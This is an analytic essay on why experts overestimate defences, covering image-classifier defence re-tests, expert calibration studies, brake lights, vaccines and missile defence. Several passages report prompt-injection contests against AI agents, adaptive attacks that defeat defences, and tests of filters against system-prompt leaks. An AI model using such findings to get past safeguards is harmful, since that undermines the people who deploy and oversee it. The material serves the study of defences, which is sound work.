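Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which over 500 people attacked defended and undefended agents. At least one person succeeded in every challenge, but the success rate for individual submissions ranged from about 0% to 44%. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defence MELON cut that rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. If tries were independent, an attacker with 50 of them would almost certainly succeed at 11.1% but would have only an 18% chance at 0.4%, so a defence that a crowd defeats can still stop most individuals.

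These contest figures are only a rough guide to how much a defence helps. With some models, attacks succeeded more often when the Protect AI filter was in place, in one case 32.5% of the time compared with 12.8% without it. Differences in the participants' skill and effort probably explain this better than any effect of the filter.

Giving adaptive attackers many tries also makes it harder to tell what caused a gap between their results and those of static attackers, who usually get one. The gap reflects both the extra tries and the adaptation. This distinction hardly matters for forecasting a field outcome, because real attackers can both persist and adapt. But an inventor deciding which test to add needs to know which of the two the original testing lacked.

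The last objection, that re-testers sometimes count something different as a success, applies less to the image studies, where they generally kept the inventors' own limits on how much an attacker could alter an image. Sometimes they held their attacks to a stricter standard. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested random resizing, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences and offered to share their code or altered images. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

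The 2017 study is less reliable on this point because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors, whose inventors had not released their code. A poor copy could perform worse than the original. For language models, Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted, even if it then failed to do what the user had asked, which might have alerted the user. Zhang and colleagues recorded three stages, from reaching the attacker's page to completing the attacker's final objective. Their averages of about 92% are for the final stage, so a loose definition of success does not explain them.

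### Defences that held, at least in part

Of the defences in the image studies, adversarial training most clearly performed as claimed. The developer repeatedly alters images to fool the current version of the classifier and trains it to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the published claims for the leading version, which still labelled 47% of altered images correctly under their attacks. A related method, cascade adversarial training, scored 15%, compared with a published figure of 16%. The inventors of both methods had used strong attacks from the start and claimed less than most of their competitors did.

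Training a classifier on altered images protects it only partly. One classifier trained this way labelled only 47% of altered images correctly, and training against one type of alteration gives limited protection against others. Adding a second defence was meant to improve accuracy but sometimes lowered it, to 30% with thermometer encoding and to almost zero with k-winners-take-all. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a classifier does not learn to resist stronger attacks if the attacks used in training often fail to fool it.

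Carlini and Wagner considered one of the ten detectors from 2017 "not completely broken". This detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and checks whether the answers agree. An attacker who knew about the detector still succeeded 98% of the time, but had to alter colour images about five times as much as without it. People still could not see the changes.

The most striking success in the 2026 tests was an output filter, ordinary software that blocks a chatbot's reply if it contains text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in any run, but the total number of attacks is uncertain. They report 15,000, yet they ran the filter three times alone and three times combined with all their other defences, which would make 30,000 at the stated 5,000 attacks per run.

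The filter tested by Deep and colleagues looks for exact pieces of text, and so does the program that counted the leaks. A reply that gave away a secret in altered form could pass the filter and still not count as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore shows only that the filter reliably stops exact copies, not that the secrets were safe. The method suits a password or an access code, which the software can recognise, but would be much less useful against harmful advice, which a model can phrase in many different ways. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

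Deep and colleagues emphasise the filter, but their combined defences also did well without it. Without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, although most of the component defences had failed badly when used alone. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counted for 0.30, so none of the recorded leaks can have included an exact copy of a secret. The test ended after 500 rounds, and a longer test might have ended differently, because the single defences had failed suddenly after long quiet periods.

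## Expert predictions scored against outcomes

Re-tests of machine-learning defences don't show what the inventors expected, because a published test result is not a stated prediction. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people for a probability or a range before the outcome is known, then scoring it afterwards. Few of these studies concern defences. The largest covers tens of thousands of judgments about world affairs, while those closest to forecasting how well a defence will work have one or two outcomes to score, or none yet.

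### National security officials

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials at military colleges in the United States, Canada and Norway and at NATO's college. About three-quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman analyses the resulting 63,130 judgments in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

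The officials were correct on 57% of the judgments they made with 90% confidence. Friedman also reports their accuracy at other confidence levels. The table compares their results at two of these levels with those of participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large public tournament for forecasting world events, and those of 775 online respondents who took the same survey as one group of officials.

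| Stated chance | Officials | Good Judgment Project | Online respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the online respondents, who are the fairer comparison because they answered the same questions. When officials claimed complete certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

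Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25, even though they could generally tell likelier statements from less likely ones.

The officials' 90% judgments show how overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of knowledge. Since 57% of those statements were true, the judgments scored about 0.35 on average (0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9²), where lower is better. Answers of 57% would have scored about 0.25. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

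The errors were larger for statements that the officials thought were probably true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 33 percentage points less often than they expected, while those they gave a 10% chance were true 22 points more often. The choice of statements could have caused this difference, so Friedman worded each of 280 questions in two opposite ways. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more.

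The average answers to each pair should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110% overall and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman describes this as a "tendency towards confirming rather than refuting possibilities they are asked to consider".

If the same tendency affects forecasts of defences, the answer will depend on the wording of the question. For example, one panel might give an interceptor a 75% chance of hitting its target, while another panel, asked for the chance that it will miss, might say 35%, which implies only a 65% chance of a hit. The specialists in the 2012 cyber-defence exercise overestimated how often attackers would succeed. That fits the pattern, but the exercise covered only one scenario, and estimating a rate is a different task from judging whether a statement is true.

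Only 2,546 of the judgments in Friedman's survey were about future events, as efficacy forecasts are. The officials were even more overconfident about these, though this may be because the questions were harder. They also answered from intuition, without the time or analysis that a real decision might get, and two minutes of training made them less overconfident. Survey writers may also favour questions with surprising answers, which would make almost any group look overconfident but can't explain why the answers to opposite questions add up to more than 100%.

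Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes, who found that 1,514 forecasts made by Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East in their actual work were systematically underconfident. He also cites Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman suggests that an organisation's procedures may reduce its members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. Forecasts for new defences usually pass through an organisation too, so subtracting 33 points from every 90% forecast would be a mistake.

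### An embankment and a robustness benchmark

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that people who assess hazards eventually have to rely on judgment, even when they have plenty of statistics. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke tested such judgment by asking geotechnical experts, who study how soil and rock behave under load, to predict when an embankment would fail. This task is closer to forecasting how well a defence will work than a survey about world affairs is, because the experts were predicting the limits of a physical structure.

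When many experts predict the failure of the same embankment, their forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because the experts may share an error. An embankment also has no opponent looking for its weakest point, so experts who predicted its failure accurately might still do badly with a defence whose attackers adapt.

One prediction in an AI forecasting contest concerned a defence against attackers. Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks (standard tests) by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). People on the platform Hypermind made the predictions in the summer of 2021. The table compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

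| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, school and professional exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

AI systems fell short of the forecast only on the last benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist adversarial examples. The forecasters expected the best classifier to get 29.6% of the altered pictures wrong, but it got 33.4% wrong.

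This is weak evidence of overconfidence. The result fell within the forecasters' 90% confidence range, and when Steinhardt returned to the contest in 2023, he scored only the mathematics and exam benchmarks. The error was also much smaller than those found in re-tests of individual defences, such as thermometer encoding, which fell from 80% to 30%. This is probably because the forecasters were predicting the best score in the whole field, so the failure of one defence would have made little difference if another held up. A company that has installed a particular defence has no such protection.

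The forecasters made much larger errors about what AI systems could do. The results for mathematics and exam questions were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the four forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, two or more results would have fallen outside those ranges only about 5% of the time. The two misses were probably not independent, since both benchmarks test language models and the same advances may have raised both scores.

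The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give on some questions, and the average participant stood to earn only about $20 per question. The record mathematics score appeared on the day of the deadline, so the forecast would have looked far better if the score had come out a day later. But Steinhardt had separately paid a group with a good forecasting record about $2,500 to predict the mathematics score for 2026, using software that didn't limit the range. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

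Forecasters who assess a defence carefully may still overestimate it if they underestimate how quickly attackers' AI tools will improve. An estimate of the defence's strength based on what those tools can do today will be too high once the tools get better, as happened when an AI model found the weakness in HAWK.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In a more recent experiment, experts overestimated how much practical help AI would give beginners. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in human cells.

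Active Site randomly assigned the novices to two groups. One could use the internet but not language models, and the other could use both, including some models from the summer of 2025 without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks. The table gives the median predictions. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

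| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five successful novices in the first group and four in the second. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference between 12% and 6.6%, but it is a poor explanation for the error for the second group. Four successes among about 77 novices give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the underlying rate, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. The forecasters' main mistake was to expect a large benefit from language models, when the trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

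The trial measured an offensive capability, with the novices standing in for people who might want to make a dangerous virus and the models for a tool that could help them. The forecasters therefore overestimated a threat, and their errors are not evidence that people overestimate defences. A government that relied on their predictions would have been too cautious about the models of mid-2025.

The result still matters for forecasting safeguards, because estimating a safeguard's effect requires knowing roughly how attackers would do without it. Suppose a company had accepted the forecast of 27%, added a safeguard to its model, and then found that 5% of novices succeeded. It might conclude that the safeguard had stopped four-fifths of the novices who would otherwise have succeeded. But in the actual trial, about 5% succeeded with access to models that included some without safeguards, so the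 new safeguard might have had no effect.

Virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but made the least accurate predictions. Parry and colleagues are cautious about this ranking because the groups were small and none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. Steinhardt, by contrast, judged that the AI experts in a separate 2022 tournament had made better predictions about mathematics and exam scores than the superforecasters. He compared their predictions with newer forecasts because the results were not yet available. The two comparisons give little reason to prefer either kind of forecaster for every question about AI.

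Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered another one after seeing the results. They now expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of their answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. Their close agreement doesn't mean anyone could predict the result that precisely, because even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a group of 77 novices could easily produce a result of 4% or 10% by chance.

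### How far safeguards might reduce biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, comes closer to asking how well AI safeguards will work. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI became more capable or if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

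The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The institute then asked the experts to assume two safeguards as well: AI companies would keep their most advanced models under their own control and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

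These figures imply that the safeguards would reduce the total risk by 68%, or remove about 89% of the risk that AI had added. Both percentages are approximate, because they compare medians and the median expert may be a different person in each scenario. They also combine two very different safeguards, so they don't show how much either would reduce the risk alone. The re-tests of jailbreak defences give reason to doubt that the first would hold against persistent attackers, but screening orders could still stop someone who had obtained instructions from a model.

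The forecast is unresolved because it concerns 2028, and that year's events will probably not settle it. It applies only if its assumptions come true. Even then, the chance of a year without such an epidemic is 98.75% if the risk is 1.25% and 99.6% if the risk is 0.4%, so a year without one would be little evidence of whether the safeguards worked. Telling the two rates apart with any confidence would take several hundred years of data. Researchers could make more progress by scoring intermediate steps, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards or a supplier's screening.

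The participants also made predictions about AI's abilities, and at least one proved wrong within months. Most expected that AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert thought that AI matching the virologists would raise the annual epidemic risk to 1.5%.

This panel underestimated how well AI would answer difficult questions about laboratory work, while the panel for the Active Site trial overestimated how much AI would help beginners do such work. These errors need not contradict each other, because the panels forecast different things. Answering a question correctly is only one step in a long practical task, and a beginner still has to know what to ask and carry out the advice.

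### Vaccines against COVID-19

COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest case of experts underestimating a defence in a recorded forecast. A vaccine's efficacy is the proportion by which it reduces the rate of disease among people who receive it. If 2% of unvaccinated people fall ill and 1% of vaccinated people do, the efficacy is 50%.

*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022) reports monthly predictions collected from trained forecasters and from experts in vaccines and infectious disease between July and September 2020. McAndrew's *A consensus of probabilistic predictions by experts and trained forecasters* summarizes expert predictions made before any vaccine was approved. The experts' median prediction for the efficacy of the first approved vaccine was 50%, with an 80% range of 26% to 76%. They warned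 that the vaccine might not be effective enough to produce herd immunity, in which so many people are immune that the disease stops spreading widely.

The first authorised vaccines did much better in their trials than the experts had expected, exceeding even the top of their range. The experts underestimated the vaccines, but a single result outside their range does not establish overprecision. They did better on timing. They thought a vaccine would probably be approved by January 2021, and regulators authorised the first ones for emergency use in December 2020.

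The wording of the question may have made low forecasts more likely. The question was about the first approved vaccine, and regulators would not approve one that had performed badly in its trial. An expert who pictured a typical candidate, including those that would fail, would underestimate the one that succeeded. Similarly, a buyer who evaluates only defences that have passed a demanding test should expect them to work better than a typical candidate, provided that the test resembles future attacks.

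The choice of unit also matters in forecasts of vaccine safety. In Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020), experts gave a median probability of 98% that health authorities or researchers would attribute at least ten serious adverse events, within a year, to the first vaccine approved in the United States through the normal process. They also expected any approved vaccine to be safe for most people, which is consistent with the first prediction because ten events among 100 million vaccinated people would be a rate of one in ten million.

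Vaccine trials also resemble field conditions more closely than most tests of weapons or AI safeguards. Volunteers go about their lives and, unlike operators in a scripted missile test, encounter the real threat at unplanned times. No adversary studies the vaccine during the trial to find a way around it, but the virus can evolve afterwards, so even an accurate forecast of the trial result could overestimate how well the vaccine would prevent infection by later variants.

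## Explanations for the overconfidence, and how well each is supported

Experts underestimated the COVID-19 vaccines, so whatever makes people overestimate defences does not always do so. There are five main possible explanations: forecasters may overlook ways a defence can fail, pick a defence that tested well partly by luck, test it in easier conditions than it will meet, ignore how attackers will respond, or have something to gain from optimism. More than one of these can apply in the same case. But they would cause forecasts to go wrong in different places and at different times, so the cases described so far support some explanations and weaken others.

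### Failure paths that nobody listed

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use it to estimate how likely the failure is, and their estimate will be too low if a branch is missing. In principle, they can correct for this by reserving some probability for causes not shown. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this with a tree for a car that won't start.

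One group of college students saw a full tree with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch shown. Students who saw a short tree and noticed what was missing should have put the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the average share of failures that each group put under "all other problems".

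| Who, and which branches were missing | Full tree | Short tree | Share that would have covered the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics moved 41% of the missing branches' share into "all other problems", while the two groups of students moved 16% and 28%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems too harsh. Still, the mechanics missed more than half of the share, and there were only 29 of them, so the exact figure is uncertain.

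The "correct" shares in the last column come from the answers of other people who saw the full tree. Nobody compared the answers with records of why cars fail to start. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made people think it more important, so a very detailed tree might make them overestimate the causes it shows. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several explanations for the effect, including how credible people found the story behind the tree. Someone who trusts whoever drew a diagram has some reason to assume that it shows the main causes.

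A follow-up study by Fischhoff and colleagues is more relevant to forecasts of defences. People who saw a shortened fault tree gave the car a lower overall chance of failing than people who saw the full tree. An engineer working from an incomplete list of possible failures might be too optimistic about a defence for the same reason.

Engineers have certainly missed important ways that real systems can fail. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

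If omission is the main cause of overconfidence, defences should fail mostly in ways that forecasters had not listed. The encryption scheme SIKE failed in such a way. But existing techniques broke most of the image defences in the re-tests, and if Franklin is right, the Royal Navy knew that submarines could attack on the surface at night. In those cases somebody knew how the defence could fail, but the forecast still did not reflect it.

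Omission should also make people overestimate attacks, because an attack takes several steps too, and forecasters can overlook the ones that go wrong. This may be why experts expected too many novices to succeed in the virus trial and why security specialists overestimated the attackers in the 2012 exercise. None of the other explanations accounts as naturally for overestimates of both defenses and attacks.

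### Choosing the defence that scored best

Suppose a buyer tests ten defences, each of which truly stops 60% of attacks. Each defence gets 24 independent trials, so its measured score has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The tests are unbiased, so the scores will scatter around 60%, but the highest will be about 75% on average. If the buyer installs the top scorer and expects it to stop 75% of attacks, it will stop only 60%.

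Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that even if the estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select an option with a favourable error. The average shortfall grows with the number of options. In their simplest example, three options have equal true values, and the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54, which gives the 15 points in the buyer's case, and with 30 it is about 2.

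Real defences differ in quality, which reduces the problem. If the ten true success rates also varied around 60%, with a standard deviation of ten points, the top scorer would average about 82% in the test and 71% in use, a gap of 11 points instead of 15. When Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations, they confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more.

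Uneven testing makes the problem worse. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal uses a model of charities to show that an option measured with more error is more likely to rank first. A buyer who compares many defences may therefore choose one that hardly anybody has tested.

Chance in the test results can't explain the largest failures in machine learning, such as a published success rate of 80% for a defence whose true rate is 30%. With 1,000 test images, the standard error for a defence that succeeds 60% of the time is only about 1.5 points, so the best of ten such defences would score about 62%.

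A test can also be wrong because its attack was weak, and using more images doesn't correct that. If ten teams test their own defences with attacks of varying strength, the highest published score may well come from the team with the weakest attack. A conference that favours high scores would then select for bad tests. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require re-testing the defences in rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

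The buyer can easily check the basic version of the explanation by repeating the same test on the winner, whose score should fall back towards 60%. If the score holds up and the defence then fails in use, something else must be the cause. The optimizer's curse also applies only where somebody has made a choice. It could have contributed to the high failure rate among NIST's selections, but 21 of the 69 submissions had failed before NIST selected any.

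### Tests that differ from ordinary use

The third brake light is a useful case because no opponent was trying to defeat it. The lamp is mounted in the centre of a car's rear, generally higher than the other two, and is meant to help the driver behind notice sooner that the car is braking. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, required it on all new cars from the 1986 model year.

The evidence before the forecast looked excellent. Three trials of a high-mounted brake lamp gave nearly the same result. In the largest, described in *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981), 5,400 telephone company vehicles, half of them with the lamp, drove 55 million miles in a year. The other two trials used taxis in Washington and New York. NHTSA rounded the result down slightly and forecast in 1983 that the lamp would prevent 33% of rear impacts. In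 *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, Kahane and Hertz (1998) later estimated the lamp's actual effect from police reports in eight states.

| | Reduction in rear impacts |
|---|---|
| Three fleet trials | 34–36% |
| Forecast in 1983 | 33% |
| Result for 1986 | 5.1% |
| Result for 1987 | 8.5% |
| Result for 1988 | 7.2% |
| Average result for 1989–95 | 4.3% |

The forecast was nearly eight times the long-term result. The 95% confidence interval for the long-term result is 2.9% to 5.8%, so random variation in the later data can't explain the difference. Farmer's *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (1996), an independent study of insurance claims, found a 5% reduction for 1986 to 1991.

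The usual explanation is that drivers got used to the lamp, which was a novelty during the trials but was on most cars by 1995. The trials could not have measured this, because widespread adoption changed the conditions. Kahane and Hertz found some support for the idea in chain collisions. In 1987 the lamp worked better in crashes involving three or more vehicles than in those involving two, but in 1989–95 it worked only about half as well, perhaps because drivers had learned to ignore a lamp two cars ahead.

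But familiarity probably explains only part of the fall. About 85% of the drop from the forecast to the long-term result had already happened by 1987, when most cars on the road still lacked the lamp. The effect also grew from 1986 to 1987, when it should have shrunk if novelty was wearing off. Drivers in the trials reported their own collisions, whereas the later figures came from the police, but Kahane and Hertz doubted that differences in the data could account for the whole decline. The trials clearly overstated the benefit, but the reasons are only partly known.

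NHTSA's forecast of injuries was much better. The agency predicted that the lamp would prevent 40,000 injuries a year, and Kahane and Hertz put the long-term figure at 58,000 to 70,000. The later figure is not strictly comparable, since it also covers light trucks and injuries not reported to the police. But the agency had used cautious assumptions to estimate separately how faster braking would change crash speeds, rather than applying its 33% to injuries. The lamp also remained well worth its cost, saving about $655 million a year in property damage for about $206 million.

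An artificial intelligence system's performance can drop in a similar way when the scene changes. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes an experimental program for spotting missiles in images. Its developers had trained it on pictures of a single missile taken at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it worked about 25% of the time, and its confidence in its wrong answers was 90%.

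A mismatch between tests and use can explain overconfidence only if tests are usually easier than use, as scripted weapons trials are. If the differences were random, forecasts should be too low about as often as too high. Tests can also be harder than real conditions, as Anthropic suggests of its own tests with hundreds of attempts per scenario. The explanation would be much weaker if forecasts based on realistic trials were just as optimistic.

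### Attackers who respond

A success rate measured before deployment is an average over the attacks that testers or attackers were using at the time. Suppose a filter stops 95% of a common kind of attack but only 20% of a rare kind. If 90% of attacks are the common kind, the filter stops 87.5% of them overall. After deployment, attackers notice which attempts get through, and soon 90% of attacks are the kind that was rare. The filter now stops 27.5%. The filter has not changed and the original measurement was correct, but that measurement was much too high as a forecast.

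People can cause a similar shift without hostile intent. Slovic and colleagues cite dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the land they protect. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

Attackers have more reason than homeowners to look for gaps in a defence. Lin describes a military recognition system for guarding a perimeter, which its developers had trained on how people walk and move. A squad of marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of themselves, or somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet. Testing the system on people walking normally would have revealed little about how well it would detect the marines.

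Military planners use the term "fallacy of the last move" for the belief that one new weapon will bring a lasting advantage, as if the other side would not respond. Lin's main example is MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads for separate targets. American officials promoted it in the early 1970s partly as a way to overcome Soviet missile defences. They assumed that the United States would keep its lead for a generation, but the Soviet Union soon built its own version, using larger missiles that could carry more warheads each.

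If attackers adapting is the main cause of overconfidence, a defence should work about as well as forecast at first, then get worse as attackers learn. British sonar roughly fits this pattern, since U-boats changed their tactics only after heavy losses. But the effect of the third brake light on cars also halved between 1987 and 1989, although nobody was trying to defeat it, so a decline alone does not show that attackers have adapted.

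Some defences also did badly before any attacker could respond. American interceptors missed targets that their own side had launched, and six of the ten detectors in the 2017 study did much worse than reported even against an attacker who did not know they were there.

Encryption poses a different problem for the explanation that forecasters forget attackers adapt. Designers who enter a public competition almost certainly know that attackers will adapt, yet nearly half of the 69 submissions failed. A designer can expect attackers to look for a weakness without knowing whether one exists.

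### Incentives and the inside view

People who develop a defence often have good reasons to sound confident. Programme managers compete with each other for money, and if a project loses its funding early, its developers never get the chance to show that it works. Lin calls deliberate exaggeration to secure funding "strategic misrepresentation". The officials who rely on such a forecast may believe it even if the manager does not.

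Sincere people can reach the same result through motivated reasoning. Lin explains that people ask whether they can believe evidence they like, but whether they must believe evidence they dislike. Small differences in how strictly they judge evidence can have a large effect. Suppose a defence succeeds in 60 of 100 tests. If its developers accept every success but dismiss half of the failures as flukes caused by bad weather or a faulty part, they are left with 60 successes in 80 tests, or 75%.

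Researchers who publish defences for machine-learning models may do something similar. They improve a defence when a test attack succeeds, but once an attack fails, they have a result worth publishing and little reason to keep trying. Even an honest inventor who works this way will tend to stop testing when the defence looks best. Several teams in the re-tests had stopped their attacks too soon, though we can't tell why from the re-tests.

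Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that planners usually take an "inside view", forecasting from the details of their own project and imagining how it will unfold. They seldom take the "outside view", which means looking at how similar projects turned out. Planners who take the inside view tend to see their project as special and give little weight to problems that nobody can picture yet. This explanation applies even when forecasters have nothing at stake.

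The Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, looks like an example. According to Slovic and colleagues, a congressional committee blamed the disaster on engineers who were certain they had solved all of the many serious problems that came up during construction. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. But engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam, so they had no figure to compare with that record.

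In missile defence, officials were confident long before GMD. In 1966 the secretary of the US Army, Stanley Resor, told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" for one proposed system. The government opened a single site in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts about how well it would handle a large attack. General James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, said that "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it". The programme spent tens of billions of dollars and never deployed a defensive weapon.

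Lin's essay appeared in 2026 as part of a discussion in the *Texas National Security Review*, and the question it raises is still disputed. New defence companies claim they can avoid the old failures by investing their own money, delivering simple versions early and improving them through software updates. Lin replies that this confidence comes from their business model, not an established record. He accepts that some optimism is necessary, since nobody would otherwise attempt anything difficult, and cites the political scientist Dominic Johnson, who argues that overconfidence can help people persevere.

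Lin also gives a case in which the doubters were wrong. In the 1970s many people questioned whether GPS satellite navigation was feasible, and government auditors complained in 1977 that its future users had not established a need for it. It is now part of nearly every American military vehicle and weapon. Lin concludes that people tend to overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This may be less true of defences than of navigation, because attackers look for new faults in a defence while engineers are fixing the known ones.

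Lin's examples show that officials were enthusiastic, but few include a predicted success rate that anyone could check against results. Many are statements that a weapon would be "revolutionary" or "game-changing", and he selected them to illustrate hype, so they are weak evidence of how large forecast errors usually are.

If incentives were the main cause, people with nothing to gain should make much better forecasts. The officials in Friedman's surveys had no budget to win and were still badly overconfident, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is also mixed for the inside view, which implies that the people closest to a project should be the most optimistic. Virologists made the highest forecasts in the trial with novices, but the Royal Navy's sonar specialists were more cautious than the planners who relied on them.

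### What attackers add

Forecasts can be overconfident even without an attacker. The forecast for the third brake light was far too high, and the ranges in the embankment experiment of the 1970s were far too narrow. In that experiment, seven engineers each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the height at which the embankment would fail, and none of the ranges contained it. If their errors were independent, seven well-calibrated engineers would have had less than a 1% chance of all missing.

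It is harder to say whether attackers make overestimation worse. One rough comparison uses the share of harm that a defence prevents. NHTSA expected the brake light to prevent 33% of rear impacts, but it prevented 4.3%, about an eighth as much. Nasr and colleagues tested seven defences on Gemini. Static attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average against the defences and 30% without them, so the defences prevented about 44% of the successes. Adaptive attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average against the defences and 100% without them, so the defences prevented about 10%, roughly a quarter as much.

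By this measure, the brake light lost more of its apparent benefit than the AI defences did. One example can't support a general rule, especially one that is well known partly because its benefit fell so far. But the comparison undermines the assumption that large gaps between performance in tests and in use must be caused by clever opponents.

Attackers matter more for later forecasts, made once a defence has a track record. The brake light's effect stayed close to 4.3% for seven years, so a few years of crash data were enough to make a good forecast. A defence that faces attackers may never become this predictable. SIKE, for example, survived more than four years of public study and was then broken within weeks.

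Attackers can also concentrate on a defence's weakest point. In 1989–95 the brake light prevented about 5.5% of rear impacts in two-vehicle crashes but only 2.5% in crashes involving more vehicles, and it worked less well at night and near traffic signals. The average of 4.3% is still useful because drivers do not seek out the situations in which the light helps least. Someone attacking a computer system would look for the situations in which its defences work least well, so the defender would get the lowest level of protection instead of the average.

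### Whether failures are simply easier to remember

All five explanations assume that there is a pattern to explain. A sceptic could answer that people simply remember failures better than successes.

There is good evidence that memory works this way for other risks. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated less dramatic ones, and telling them to avoid this bias did not help. On average they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Researchers later found the same bias in two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed nearly 100 times as many people.

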